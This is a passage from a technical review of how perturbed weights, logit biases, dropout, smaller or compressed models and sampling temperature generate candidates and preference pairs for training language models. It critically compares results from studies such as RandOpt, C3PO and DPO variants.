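Perturbed models might produce useful candidates because better models lie close to the trained one in weight space. Or they might help only because their answers vary and each model's tendencies persist throughout an answer. In that case, persistent noise on the output should work as well and take less compute. Researchers have tested this by changing only a method's source of noise. Most of these tests measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it learns from its candidates, so they give only indirect evidence about training.

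### Guessing weights at random

The strongest case for the weights themselves comes from *Neural Thickets*. Its method, RandOpt, uses no gradients:

1. Create 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of the model, each with a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Have every copy answer the same 200 training problems and record its score.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new problem to all 50 copies and return their most common answer.

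Gan and Isola claim that this works because improved models are dense around the weights of a large pretrained model. If $s$ is a model's score on a task, they define the density of improvements of at least $m$ as

$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta+\sigma\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

Among 500 perturbed copies of each of several models, the share that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

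They also claim that the improved copies are specialists that get better at one task and worse at others. To measure this, they ranked the copies on seven tasks and computed $D = 1-\bar\rho$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between rankings across pairs of tasks. $D$ rose with model size. But $D$ is close to 1 whenever a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. That would also happen if the copies hardly differed and their ranks were mostly test noise. If gains on one task usually came with losses on the others, $D$ would be above 1.

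On Countdown, RandOpt raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6% and that of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. GRPO reached 10.0% and 68.5% with the same training compute. However, RandOpt used 50 votes per problem, while the GRPO models gave a single answer. When OLMo models trained with GRPO, PPO or evolution strategies also used voting, they reached about 79%.

Some of RandOpt's improvement came only from formatting. On GSM8K, it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy to 86.7%. Of the gain, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

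### Moving the noise to the logits

Dufour and colleagues kept RandOpt's selection and voting and changed only the noise, first by perturbing less of the network. On Countdown, noise in all the weights raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in a single decoder block (one of the network's repeated layers) gave much of that gain whichever block they chose, though later blocks worked best. Even noise in one component of the first block, such as a single weight matrix, gave at least 85% of the gain from noise in all the weights.

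They then left all the weights alone. Each member of the ensemble was the original model with its own fixed random logit bias. As a simpler alternative, they sampled 50 answers from the original model at a temperature of 0.7 and took a vote, with no selection. These are the results on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

| Task | Original model | Weight noise | Logit bias | Temperature and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
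| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 39.4 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

Weight noise and logit bias each had 1,000 draws, except on Countdown, where weight noise had 2,000. On MATH-500, the logit bias led weight noise by 6.6 points, or about 20 of the 300 test problems. Weight noise needed 5,000 draws to nearly match the logit bias, reaching 80.7%. Ordinary sampling with a vote also beat weight noise at 1,000 draws.

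A larger comparison used 5,000 draws of each kind of noise and the original RandOpt code, on four models and seven tasks. In 22 of the 28 cases, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The logit bias was significantly better in three cases, by as much as 7.2 points on Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Weight noise was significantly better in the other three, by 2.8 points on USPTO with OLMo and by 1.7 and 0.7 points on ROCStories with two smaller models.

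The 22 ties are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests. Three are USPTO results in which both methods scored exactly 31.9%, the score for always naming the most common type of reaction. Some others have wide margins of error. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, for example, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, but the 95% interval ran from −3.7 to 4.0. Still, a large general advantage for weight noise on these tasks should have appeared somewhere among the reasoning problems, and it didn't.

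At the smaller budget, weight noise usually did better on programming, ordering sentences and classifying reactions. One possible reason is that a fixed logit bias ignores context, so in a program it favours the same bracket or keyword even where that token breaks the code.

The papers disagree most about how well ordinary sampling with a vote works. On Countdown with OLMo, Gan and Isola report 66.8%, barely above the original model, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% using the original code's prompts and scoring. The reason for this gap is unclear. If the higher figure is right, a vote among ordinary samples does as well as 50 models selected from 5,000.

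Combining weight noise with logit bias also helped little. If the two corrected different errors, using both should have beaten using either alone, but in nine of twelve cases the combination did no better than the better single method.

### What voting and selection contribute

Individually, the selected OLMo copies were only slightly better than the original model on Countdown. In one test on 200 new problems, they averaged 69.7%, against 69.4% for perturbed copies picked at random and 67.7% for the original. The best copy gained 11 points on the selection problems but only 2.4 on the test set. Most of the rise to about 90% therefore came from voting. The copies made different mistakes, so the right answer was the most common one on most problems.

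Selection was more useful for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, voting among ordinary samples scored 24.9%, weight noise 33.2%, and the logit bias 40.4%. When most samples are bad, a vote among all of them can be worse than the model's single best guess. On MBPP with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, voting among ordinary samples lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 11.8%, while both selected ensembles stayed slightly above 27%.

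This kind of selection requires noise that stays the same from problem to problem. A perturbed model, or a model with a fixed logit bias, has the same tendencies on the selection problems as on new ones, so a good score is some evidence that it will do well again. Ordinary sampling draws new random numbers for each problem. The seventeenth sample on one problem doesn't share its noise with the seventeenth on the next, so there is no fixed variant of the model to select.

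Selection can also reward guessing the most common answer. On USPTO, weight noise and selection raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 6.3% to 24.9%, but the ensemble named the most common reaction type 76% of the time. Naming that type every time would have scored 31.9%.

GRPO has no equivalent of RandOpt's selection step, because it scores each candidate separately and doesn't compare perturbations across problems. Evolution strategies do make that comparison, since they score each perturbed model on a whole set of problems. An advantage that depends on selection may therefore apply to evolution strategies but not to GRPO.

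### Where the linear approximation fails

Dufour and colleagues use the first-order expansion from the theory section to explain why the two kinds of noise perform alike. In this expansion, small weight noise shifts the logits by $\sigma J\epsilon$. They tested it on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct with 32 random perturbations, using Countdown prompts followed by the original model's own answers. At each position in these fixed texts, they computed the perturbed model's logits and the logits the expansion predicts. Wherever the noise changed the top-ranked token, they checked whether the expansion predicted the same new token.

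| Noise scale | Changes in the top token that the expansion predicts | Where researchers used a similar scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% | C3PO on Qwen2.5-Math |
| 0.0005 | 94.7% | |
| 0.001 | 89.7% | Dufour and colleagues' weight-noise tests; C3PO on OLMo-3 |
| 0.002 | 75.9% | RandOpt, which also uses 0.001 and 0.003 |
| 0.004 | 47.2% | PSN-RLVR's usual setting |
| 0.006 | 25.3% | PSN-RLVR's best setting for pass@256 |

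PSN-RLVR, the training method of Bai and colleagues, used a noise scale at which the approximation misses more than half of the changes. It also used different models and in some experiments perturbed only some layers, so the same scale may have a different effect there. The OLMo results therefore can't show that a logit shift would reproduce PSN-RLVR's gains. C3PO is closer to the range where the approximation holds, particularly on OLMo-3. The density measurements in *Neural Thickets* used a scale of 0.005, also outside that range.

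Weight noise affects the text only through the logits, so it must amount to some shift in them. The test shows that this shift is roughly proportional to the noise when the noise is small. But the shift varies with context, so even perfect agreement would not make weight noise equivalent to a fixed logit bias.

The test also held the text fixed. When a model writes freely, one different token changes the context for everything after it, so small errors in the approximation can lead to entirely different answers. The ensembles' similar accuracy is better evidence that a fixed bias can replace weight noise.

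### The width of the target

Random search succeeds more often when a larger range of changes produces the desired behaviour. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested this idea on 18 language models. They first trained a simple adapter that adds a learned vector to the internal state at each layer, using the same vectors for every input. On 17 tasks, the adapter raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as LoRA, whose changes can depend on the input.

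They then measured how precise the vectors had to be. For nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they stretched, shrank and rotated the learned vectors and counted how many altered versions kept at least half of the original gain. Typically, a vector met this threshold when its length was between 0.61 and 1.86 times the original, or when it pointed up to 50 degrees away. These ranges measure the width of the working region in the model's internal states, not in its weights.

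Next, they ran a random search over the weights. For each behaviour and noise scale, they drew 300 perturbed copies, kept the best 20 and tested those again on new examples. They counted a copy as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points. When the cases were divided into quarters by the width of their regions, the search found experts for none of the cases in the narrowest quarter and 17% of those in the widest.

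The search found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. It found none for answering in French, writing like a pirate or writing as a grumpy critic. The rank correlation between region size and the share of experts was 0.43 among the eight models where the search found any expert, and 0.27 among all 18. Region size therefore seems to matter, but most of the variation has other causes.

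On GSM8K, the search found experts near 12 of the 18 models. Of the 20 copies tested again, 87% were experts for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but at most 3% were for ten of the other models. A model's size alone doesn't guarantee that experts are common. For a 27-billion-parameter model, only 12% of the copies were experts, perhaps because it had less room to improve by 10 points.

These results don't favour weight noise over output noise. If a constant push inside the network is enough to produce a behaviour, weight noise may be only one of many ways to supply it.

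### From answering to training

Voting accuracy is a poor guide to how useful a generator would be for GRPO. On a hard problem where most candidates make the same mistake, one generator might find the right answer 1% of the time and another 20% of the time. A vote among 50 candidates would almost always be wrong with either generator. But a group of 16 independent candidates would contain both right and wrong answers 15% of the time with the first generator and 97% of the time with the second. Weight noise and a logit bias could therefore tie in every voting test and still differ greatly in training.

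Two experiments trained models on text from perturbed copies. Gan and Isola had the 50 selected copies write 25,000 answers to 500 training problems, then trained the original model on answers to the harder problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.8% to 74.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, close to the ensemble's 76.4%, and from 79.8% to 84.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model. They did not compare this with training on ordinary samples from one model, which might have taught the answer format just as well.

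Gröger and colleagues trained their simple adapter on the answers of each of 328 GSM8K experts. On average, the adapter gained 48% of the expert's improvement. When they instead used answers from an adapter trained directly on the task, the new adapter kept 92% of that adapter's improvement. A successful perturbed model's answers therefore seem to pass on only part of its advantage, at least to a learner this simple.

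The closest training experiment to a fixed logit bias is in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (Zeng, Jing and colleagues, 2026). They left the weights alone and added a vector to the output of one layer, which stayed fixed while the model wrote a candidate. For each problem, the model wrote two candidates without a vector and two with each of three different vectors. The method learns these vectors by comparing the model's internal states on right and wrong answers to the same problem. The trainer then updates the unmodified model with GRPO, using a capped importance ratio for each token.

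For this report's question, their most useful results are the ones with random vectors. These are averages over six maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with no vectors added during testing:

| Vectors used during training | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 25.5% | 42.5% |
| One random vector at a time | 26.7% | 41.6% |
| Three random vectors | 27.8% | 45.6% |
| Three learned vectors, reversed | 27.9% | 45.2% |
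| Three learned vectors | 30.3% | 48.9% |

Three random vectors gave almost half the accuracy gain of the learned ones, without changing the weights during generation. Reversing the learned vectors, so that they pushed towards the states behind wrong answers, worked about as well as using random directions. This suggests that part of the benefit came from persistent variety. The table has no standard errors, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

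Using several vectors also did better than using one, which fits the earlier argument for mixing perturbations within a group. Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly on a frozen model by comparing pairs of answers with the same average accuracy. At least one answer was right on 40.5% of problems when the two were written with different learned vectors, against 39.0% when both used the same vector. Training steps for the text model took about 1% longer, a much smaller slowdown than with C3PO.

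A vector added inside the network differs from a fixed logit bias because the later layers process it together with the current context, so its effect on the logits can change from token to token. This method falls between weight noise and a fixed logit bias, and its success doesn't show that the fixed bias would work.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, change the logits directly during training. A small extra network takes the model's internal state as input and adds an offset to each logit. They reward this network for candidates whose result is rare in the group, such as the only success or the only failure, and discard it after training. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 45.6%, compared with 42.2% for GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, it was 57.2%, compared with 54.4%, although accuracy on GSM8K didn't improve. Noise on the output can therefore supply useful training candidates, but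 here the offset is learned and varies with context.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on candidates generated with fixed random logit biases. An easy way to run one would be to replace the four perturbed models in C3PO with four biases. One pass through the network would give the token probabilities with and without the bias, so the importance ratios would need no extra pass, and the hardware would never have to load new weights. If the biases matched C3PO's accuracy and rescued as many groups, there would be little reason to perturb the weights.

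## Preference pairs from dropout, ensembles and weakened models

Small weight noise and logit biases change a model only slightly. Researchers have also made preference pairs with networks that can differ more from the original: copies with some units switched off, separately trained models, smaller models, compressed models and old checkpoints. These methods often train one network on another network's mistakes. The source of the mistakes matters especially in DPO because, as Cho and colleagues argue, rejected answers dominate its loss. Their variant, Bounded-DPO, limits the influence of rejected answers.

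### What Monte Carlo dropout approximates

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian would average all their predictions, weighted by the posterior, but nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that a network trained with dropout already provides a way to approximate it. Each pass with dropout uses a random version of the weight matrices, with some columns set to zero. In effect, dropout training brings the distribution of these random versions as close as it can to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions.

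To use the approximation, one leaves dropout on and runs the same input $T$ times. The average of the outputs $\hat y_t$ is the prediction. For an output that is a single number, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat y_t\Big)^2$$

The last two terms measure how much the passes disagree. This is uncertainty about the model, which more data could reduce. The constant $1/\tau$ stands for randomness in the answer itself, which would remain even if one knew the right weights.

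A language model has both kinds of uncertainty. "Name an Australian city" has many good answers, so varied outputs don't show that the model lacks knowledge. "What is the capital of Australia?" has only one. Suppose that, averaged over many dropout passes, a model gives Sydney and Canberra 50% each. Every pass might give each city 50%, or half the passes might give Sydney 99% and the other half give Canberra 99%. The average has an entropy of 0.693 nats either way. In the first case, all of that entropy is within the passes. In the second, each pass has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, and the other 0.637 comes from disagreement between passes.

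One-word candidates would look the same in both cases. Longer answers could differ, provided the program keeps the same units off for the whole answer, because each confident copy would then tend to name only one city.

Disagreement between passes doesn't imply that any of them is right. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and asked for predictions far outside the data. Monte Carlo dropout still gave a nonsensical prediction, but the passes varied widely, which at least indicated that the prediction was unreliable. The theory also covers only networks trained with dropout, and switching off units in a network trained without it just damages the network.

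### Local copies and separately trained networks

Dropout could reach very different solutions, since it either keeps or removes each column. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) tested whether it does in image classifiers. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The paper compared such networks with copies of a single trained network altered in four ways: dropout, steps in random directions through weight space, and two kinds of Gaussian noise fitted to the last part of training.

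The main measure was the share of images on which two networks give different labels, adjusted for accuracy because less accurate networks disagree more anyway. At a given accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than any of the local copies. The gap widened on harder problems and with stronger networks. A local copy could be far from the original in weight space and still make nearly the same predictions.

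They also trained networks on photographs of objects and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The divergence between predictions was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for random directions and 0.034 for the simpler Gaussian noise. They give no figure for dropout on this test. Random directions, the closest match to the weight noise in earlier sections, produced about 40% as much divergence as separate training.

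An idealised model from the same paper helps show why this matters for preference pairs. Take a classifier that is 90% accurate on ten classes, and a second network that is 85% accurate. If the second network is the first with 5.6% of its labels flipped at random, it corrects the first on only 0.06% of images. If its errors are unrelated to the first network's, it corrects the first on 8.5% of images. Real networks fall between these extremes. Fort and colleagues fit their data best by assuming that wrong labels flip more easily than right ones, so perturbed copies correct somewhat more errors than random flipping would.

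Training several large language models from scratch is rarely practical, since the compute required grows in proportion to their number. Ensembles of five are common even for smaller networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond that. Fine-tuning several copies of one pretrained model takes less compute, but the copies would probably be less diverse. Fort and colleagues found that different starting weights contributed more diversity than different orderings of the data, and fine-tuned copies share their starting weights. However, one changed word can change the rest of an answer, so fine-tuned copies of a language model may differ more than fine-tuned copies of an image classifier.

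A separately trained network is useful in a preference pair mainly for its right answers, because its mistakes, like the fourth city in the theory section, may be ones the model being trained never makes.

### Dropout pairs in medical imaging

The most direct use of dropout to make preference pairs is in medical image segmentation, where a network marks which pixels belong to a tumour, polyp or blood vessel. Most of these networks are deterministic and give one mask per image. In *Model Agnostic Preference Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, Nam, Jang and colleagues (2025) get several masks per image by varying the dropout rate. They use rates from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005 for two-dimensional images, and from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.05 for three-dimensional scans.

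A program scores each mask by its overlap with the true one, using the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If the true mask $A$ has 100 pixels, the predicted mask $B$ has 80, and they share 60, the score is (2 × 60)/(100 + 80), or 0.67. The highest-scoring mask becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring mask becomes the rejected one if its score is at least 0.3 lower.

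Nam and colleagues describe this rule as a way to avoid gaps that would destabilise training, but the formula sets a minimum gap and no maximum. If any mask is far enough below the best, the worst mask is too, so the rule always pairs the best mask with the worst and skips the image if the two are less than 0.3 apart.

The network first trains normally for 100 epochs (passes through the data). It then trains for another 200 epochs with dropout off, minimizing the DPO loss plus half the usual loss against the true masks. The program makes new pairs every 50 epochs.

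No mask can score above 1, so under the 0.3 rule a rejected mask scores at most 0.7. If the clean network scores above 0.7 on an image, the rejected mask for that image must come from a network with dropout on. Before DPO, U-Net, a standard network, averaged more than 0.8 on four of the five flat-image datasets, and it probably scored even higher on the training images that supply the pairs. Most rejected masks on those datasets therefore probably came from networks with dropout on and were worse than the clean network's masks for the same images.

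The masks generated with dropout could still exaggerate the clean network's weaknesses. On images of the retina, these masks were similar for large blood vessels and varied mostly in the finest ones, which are hard to segment. But this doesn't show that they contain the same mistakes as the clean network's mask. Nam and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would compare the wrong pixels in each rejected mask with those in the clean network's mask.

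The method raised the Dice score in 33 of 35 comparisons on 2D images and 11 of 12 on 3D scans. Most gains were small. Outside Kvasir, a dataset of polyp images, the median gain on 2D images was about 1.4 points out of 100. On Kvasir, some networks had trained badly, and one network's score rose from 53.8 to 81.7.

Nam and colleagues also replaced dropout with two other sources of variety. One keeps the network's output and changes the probability above which a pixel counts as part of the mask. The other adds noise to the image. These are U-Net's Dice scores with the loss used in the main experiments:

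| Source of candidates | ISIC (skin lesions) | FIVES (retinal vessels) | Kvasir (polyps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 81.7 | 86.6 | 65.1 |
| Dropout | 82.8 | 88.1 | 74.1 |
| Different thresholds | 82.8 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| Noise in the image | 82.6 | 88.0 | 68.3 |

Dropout is clearly ahead only on Kvasir. With a different supervised loss, its lead there was smaller. Dropout scored 68.8, image noise 67.8 and thresholds 66.7, all from a baseline of 50.0. The threshold pairs differed only subtly, mostly along the edges, so it is odd that they produced most of the improvement. Part of that improvement may come from the continued training on true masks.

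On ISIC, only a minimum gap of 0.3 beat the baseline, while gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 scored below it. Nam and colleagues chose 0.3 using these same scores, which makes the small gains hard to trust. On Kvasir, every setting beat the baseline.

### Smaller models as the source of mistakes

Smaller language models are an easy source of bad answers. *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) tested this on 7,473 school maths problems with human-written solutions. It split each solution into steps and used the correct next step as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was either a smaller model's attempt at that step or the correct step with every digit replaced at random, so that "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19".

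Small models often get a single step right. In one example from the paper, Llama-2-7B correctly worked out that half of 48 is 24, and its step went into the dataset as the rejected answer. To avoid this, Lahlou and colleagues randomised the digits in the smaller models' steps as well. The comparison below is therefore not a clean test of the mistakes small models naturally make. The model in training was Falcon2-11B, and the figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

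| Source of the rejected step | GSM8K (maths) | AQuA (harder maths) | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Correct step, random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Gemma-2B, random digits | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Llama-7B, random digits | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
| Falcon2-11B after earlier DPO, random digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |

Gemma-2B, the weakest model, was the worst source of rejected steps, and using three of its steps for each correct step lowered the GSM8K score further, to 51.40. The tuned copy of Falcon2-11B did no better than Llama-7B on GSM8K, even though its mistakes should have been closest to the trained model's own. The AQuA scores are weak evidence for any ranking because the test has only 254 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3 points.

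Replacing digits at random did best on both maths tests, although a competent model would hardly ever write "32/4 = 19". The theory of DPO suggests this is because the chosen and rejected steps differ only in their digits. Everything before the first number cancels in the loss, and most of what remains concerns the numbers. A smaller model's step also differs in wording and length, so the model is trained on those differences too. Since the trained model rarely makes the rejected errors, the benefit probably comes mainly from making the right numbers more likely.

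*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) takes both answers in each pair from weak models. It trains Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, on pairs whose chosen answers come from a 3-billion-parameter model. Tülu scored on average 0.4 points higher than with the original Tülu 3 data, whose chosen answers involved much stronger models. In one version the chosen answers came from a Llama model that was worse than Tülu at GSM8K, yet Tülu's score on that test rose by 5.5 points.

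This is good evidence that a model can learn from a pair even if it wrote neither answer. Training on the difference in quality between two weak answers seems to improve a stronger model too. But the evidence doesn't show that such pairs can correct a habit of the trained model that neither weak model shares.

### Compressed copies and old checkpoints

Compressing a model can produce pairs in which the rejected answer certainly contains the trained model's own errors. In *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) rounded a model's weights from 16 bits to 4. For each prompt, the 16-bit model wrote the chosen answer and the 4-bit model wrote the rejected one, both without random sampling. The researchers then trained the 4-bit model on these pairs.

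Rounding acts here like a fixed draw of weight noise and mostly changes words where the model's top two options were already close. In one example, the 16-bit model called the circle of fifths a "musical" diagram, giving that word a probability of 46%, against 15% for "visual". Rounding changed these to 17% and 32%, and the answer went on to describe a circle with 360 degrees. After training, "musical" led again, by 30% to 23%. Lee and colleagues also separated the ways rounding changes an answer and found that the first changed word had by far the largest effect.

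On a set of conversations judged by GPT-4, the 4-bit version of Mi:dm lost 69% of its comparisons with the 16-bit version before this preference training and 40% after it. It lost 53% after a standard training method for compressed models, which brings the 4-bit model's token probabilities closer to the 16-bit model's. On a second model, Vicuna, the preference training only tied with AWQ, a compression technique that needs no such training. The preference training also didn't restore knowledge, as accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly changed.

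Nobody judged which answer in each pair was better. Lee and colleagues prove that the 16-bit answer is at least as good as the 4-bit one, but the proof assumes that the 16-bit model already represents the ideal. The 16-bit model scored lower than the 4-bit model on coding questions, at 1.11 against 1.56 out of 10, so some of the labels were probably wrong. The method also works only for training the 4-bit model, because the rejected answers contain rounding errors that the 16-bit model doesn't make.

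Old checkpoints address a different problem, the loss of contrast between answers in *self-rewarding* training. In this method, a model writes several answers, scores them itself, and trains on the best and worst with DPO. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the pairs provide a weaker training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds.

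Their remedy takes rejected answers from the past. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven answers each, and the initial model's worst answer becomes the rejected one if it scores below the current model's worst. They also train a temporary "future" model on these pairs and use its best answer as the chosen one if it beats the current model's best. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests in which GPT-4o compares its answers with those of an older GPT-4 model:

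| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval win rate | The same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8 |
| Past model only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% | 13.4 |
| Past and future models | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% | 14.6 |

The past model accounts for most of the gain. This is some evidence against the view that rejected answers must contain the current model's errors, since after a round or two the initial model's worst answers probably include faults that training has already removed. But the past model also doubles the pool, so the rejected answer is the worst of 14 instead of the worst of seven. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison with 14 answers from the current model, which would show how much the past model itself contributes. The benefit was also much smaller in other tests. On GSM8K the model scored 56.3%, against 55.0% for ordinary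 self-rewarding, and a 70-billion-parameter model gained less than a point in AlpacaEval win rate.

### When the source gives the answer away

If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the trained model can reduce the loss by learning to write less like the rejected model, without learning what makes an answer good.

Suppose that in 100 preference pairs, the rejected answer always comes from a weak model that opens with "Sure!". In 70 pairs that answer also contains a mistake, and in the other 30 it is as good as the chosen one. Avoiding answers that open with "Sure!" would select the chosen answer in all 100 pairs, while avoiding mistakes would select it in about 85, which is the 70 with mistakes plus half of the other 30 by chance. The opening is also the same in every pair, so its effects on the weights add up, while the mistakes vary from one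 problem to the next. Training would probably remove the opening first and the mistakes later, if at all.

An easy precaution is to have each model supply equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers. The rule about the opening would then be right only half the time. Taking both answers in a pair from one model also removes the clue, though other surface features, such as length, may still differ between good and bad answers.

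In safety training, if one model writes every refusal and another writes every harmful answer, the trained model might pick up the first model's phrasing without learning which requests to refuse. It could then do well on requests like those in the training data and fail on unfamiliar ones.

The experiments above give only indirect evidence about how often this happens. In PORT, random digits beat steps from smaller models. Random digits leave no trace of a different writer, but the difference in label quality could also explain the result. The old-checkpoint method produced answers about 10% longer than self-rewarding did, and adjusting for length reduced its lead from 9.8 points to 8.0, so most of the lead wasn't due to length. Tülu's gain on GSM8K is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. If the model had merely learned to write like a Llama model that was worse at maths,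 its score should have fallen.

For compressed models, learning to recognise which model wrote a response is an acceptable shortcut. The 4-bit model is supposed to write like the 16-bit one, so telling their outputs apart is close to the goal of training.

### Ensembles that choose which pair to judge

An ensemble of reward models can also select which existing candidates to compare. This is useful because human judgements are expensive, and many pairs provide little information because the better answer is obvious. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla et al., 2024) selects pairs with double Thompson sampling. The method draws a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the candidate it scores highest. It then keeps drawing until a reward model scores a different candidate highest, and sends both candidates to the judge. This applies the posterior sampling used in control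 tasks to choosing which pairs to have judged.

Suppose there are ten reward models and four candidates. Six models rank A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first. The judge then compares A with B 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%. D never appears because no model ranks it first. If pairs were chosen at random, D would be in half of them.

The method uses disagreement between reward models, not between the models that generate candidates, so the candidates can all come from ordinary output sampling. It can reduce the number of judgements needed, but it can't add an error or a solution that no candidate contains. Because it looks for the best answer, a common mistake that every reward model already scores low will rarely reach the judge. This is sensible for improving the reward models, but less suitable when the same pairs train the language model directly, since DPO needs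 the common mistake in the pair.

### Noise inside the loss

*Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (DNPO; Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) adds noise after both answers in a pair exist, rather than using it to generate them. It builds on SPIN, which treats a human-written answer as chosen and the model's own as rejected. An AI judge rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal to or better than the human ones, so DNPO first relabels each pair by score.

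It then adds random noise to the reference model's logits when computing the probability of the rejected answer. A small extra network sets the amount of noise for each token. Training adjusts this network to shrink the margin between the two answers, while the language model learns to widen it.

The noise leaves both texts unchanged, so it can't introduce a new error. It changes how hard DPO pushes on each answer, but not the direction of the push. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the noise lowers the rejected answer's reference log-probability by 10, $m$ falls from 0 to −1 and the weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$ rises from 0.050 to 0.073.

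Yang and colleagues say the noise is necessary because the chosen and rejected answers start with very different probabilities, which leaves little loss to learn from. This explanation doesn't fit the formula, because the trained model equals its reference at the start of each round. Without noise, $m$ is then 0 and the loss is 0.693, however far apart the two probabilities are. The noise may still help later in a round, once the model has separated the easy pairs and their weights have fallen.

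On six benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0% after one more round of SPIN, 59.6% with noise of a fixed size and 60.2% with trainable noise. Two rounds later, the scores were 58.6%, 58.7% and 59.2%.

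## Preference pairs sampled from one model: temperature, quality gap and diversity

Many preference datasets are built by sampling from one model, without perturbed, smaller or older networks. The model writes several answers, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. Researchers have varied the temperature and the rule for choosing the pair, but rarely the mechanism that generates the answers. Their experiments therefore can't show whether weight noise would produce better candidates, but they do show which errors are useful in a pair and so which errors any generator needs to produce.

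Most of the scores below are win rates on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. The studies used different judges, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

### Temperature

A lower temperature makes a model's wrong answers more typical of it, but it also makes the candidates more alike. The invented model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital shows both effects. Suppose it answers twice:

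| Temperature | Share of wrong answers that are Sydney | Both answers the same | Canberra paired with Sydney | Canberra paired with Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 77% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 88% | 51% | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 73% | 39% | 31% | 11% |

At a temperature of 0.5, nearly every wrong answer is the model's usual mistake, but three-quarters of the pairs contain two identical answers and provide no training signal. At a temperature of 2, more pairs are usable, but more of them correct the rarer mistake. Of the three settings, a temperature of 1 most often produces a pair that corrects the usual mistake.

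Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, tested this with an idea from search engines, which learn best from "hard negatives", wrong documents that look right. They trained Mathstral-7B, a maths model, on GSM8K with three rounds of DPO. The chosen answer was always correct, and the rejected one came from one of four sources:

1. a reply to an unrelated prompt
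2. a solution to a different maths problem
3. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at a temperature of 1
4. a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at 0.7

Test accuracy rose in that order, so the wrong solutions sampled at 0.7 were the most useful. A low temperature did little harm here because each pair had a correct answer anyway. It may also have changed which problems produced pairs, since the problems a model gets wrong at 0.7 are probably harder.

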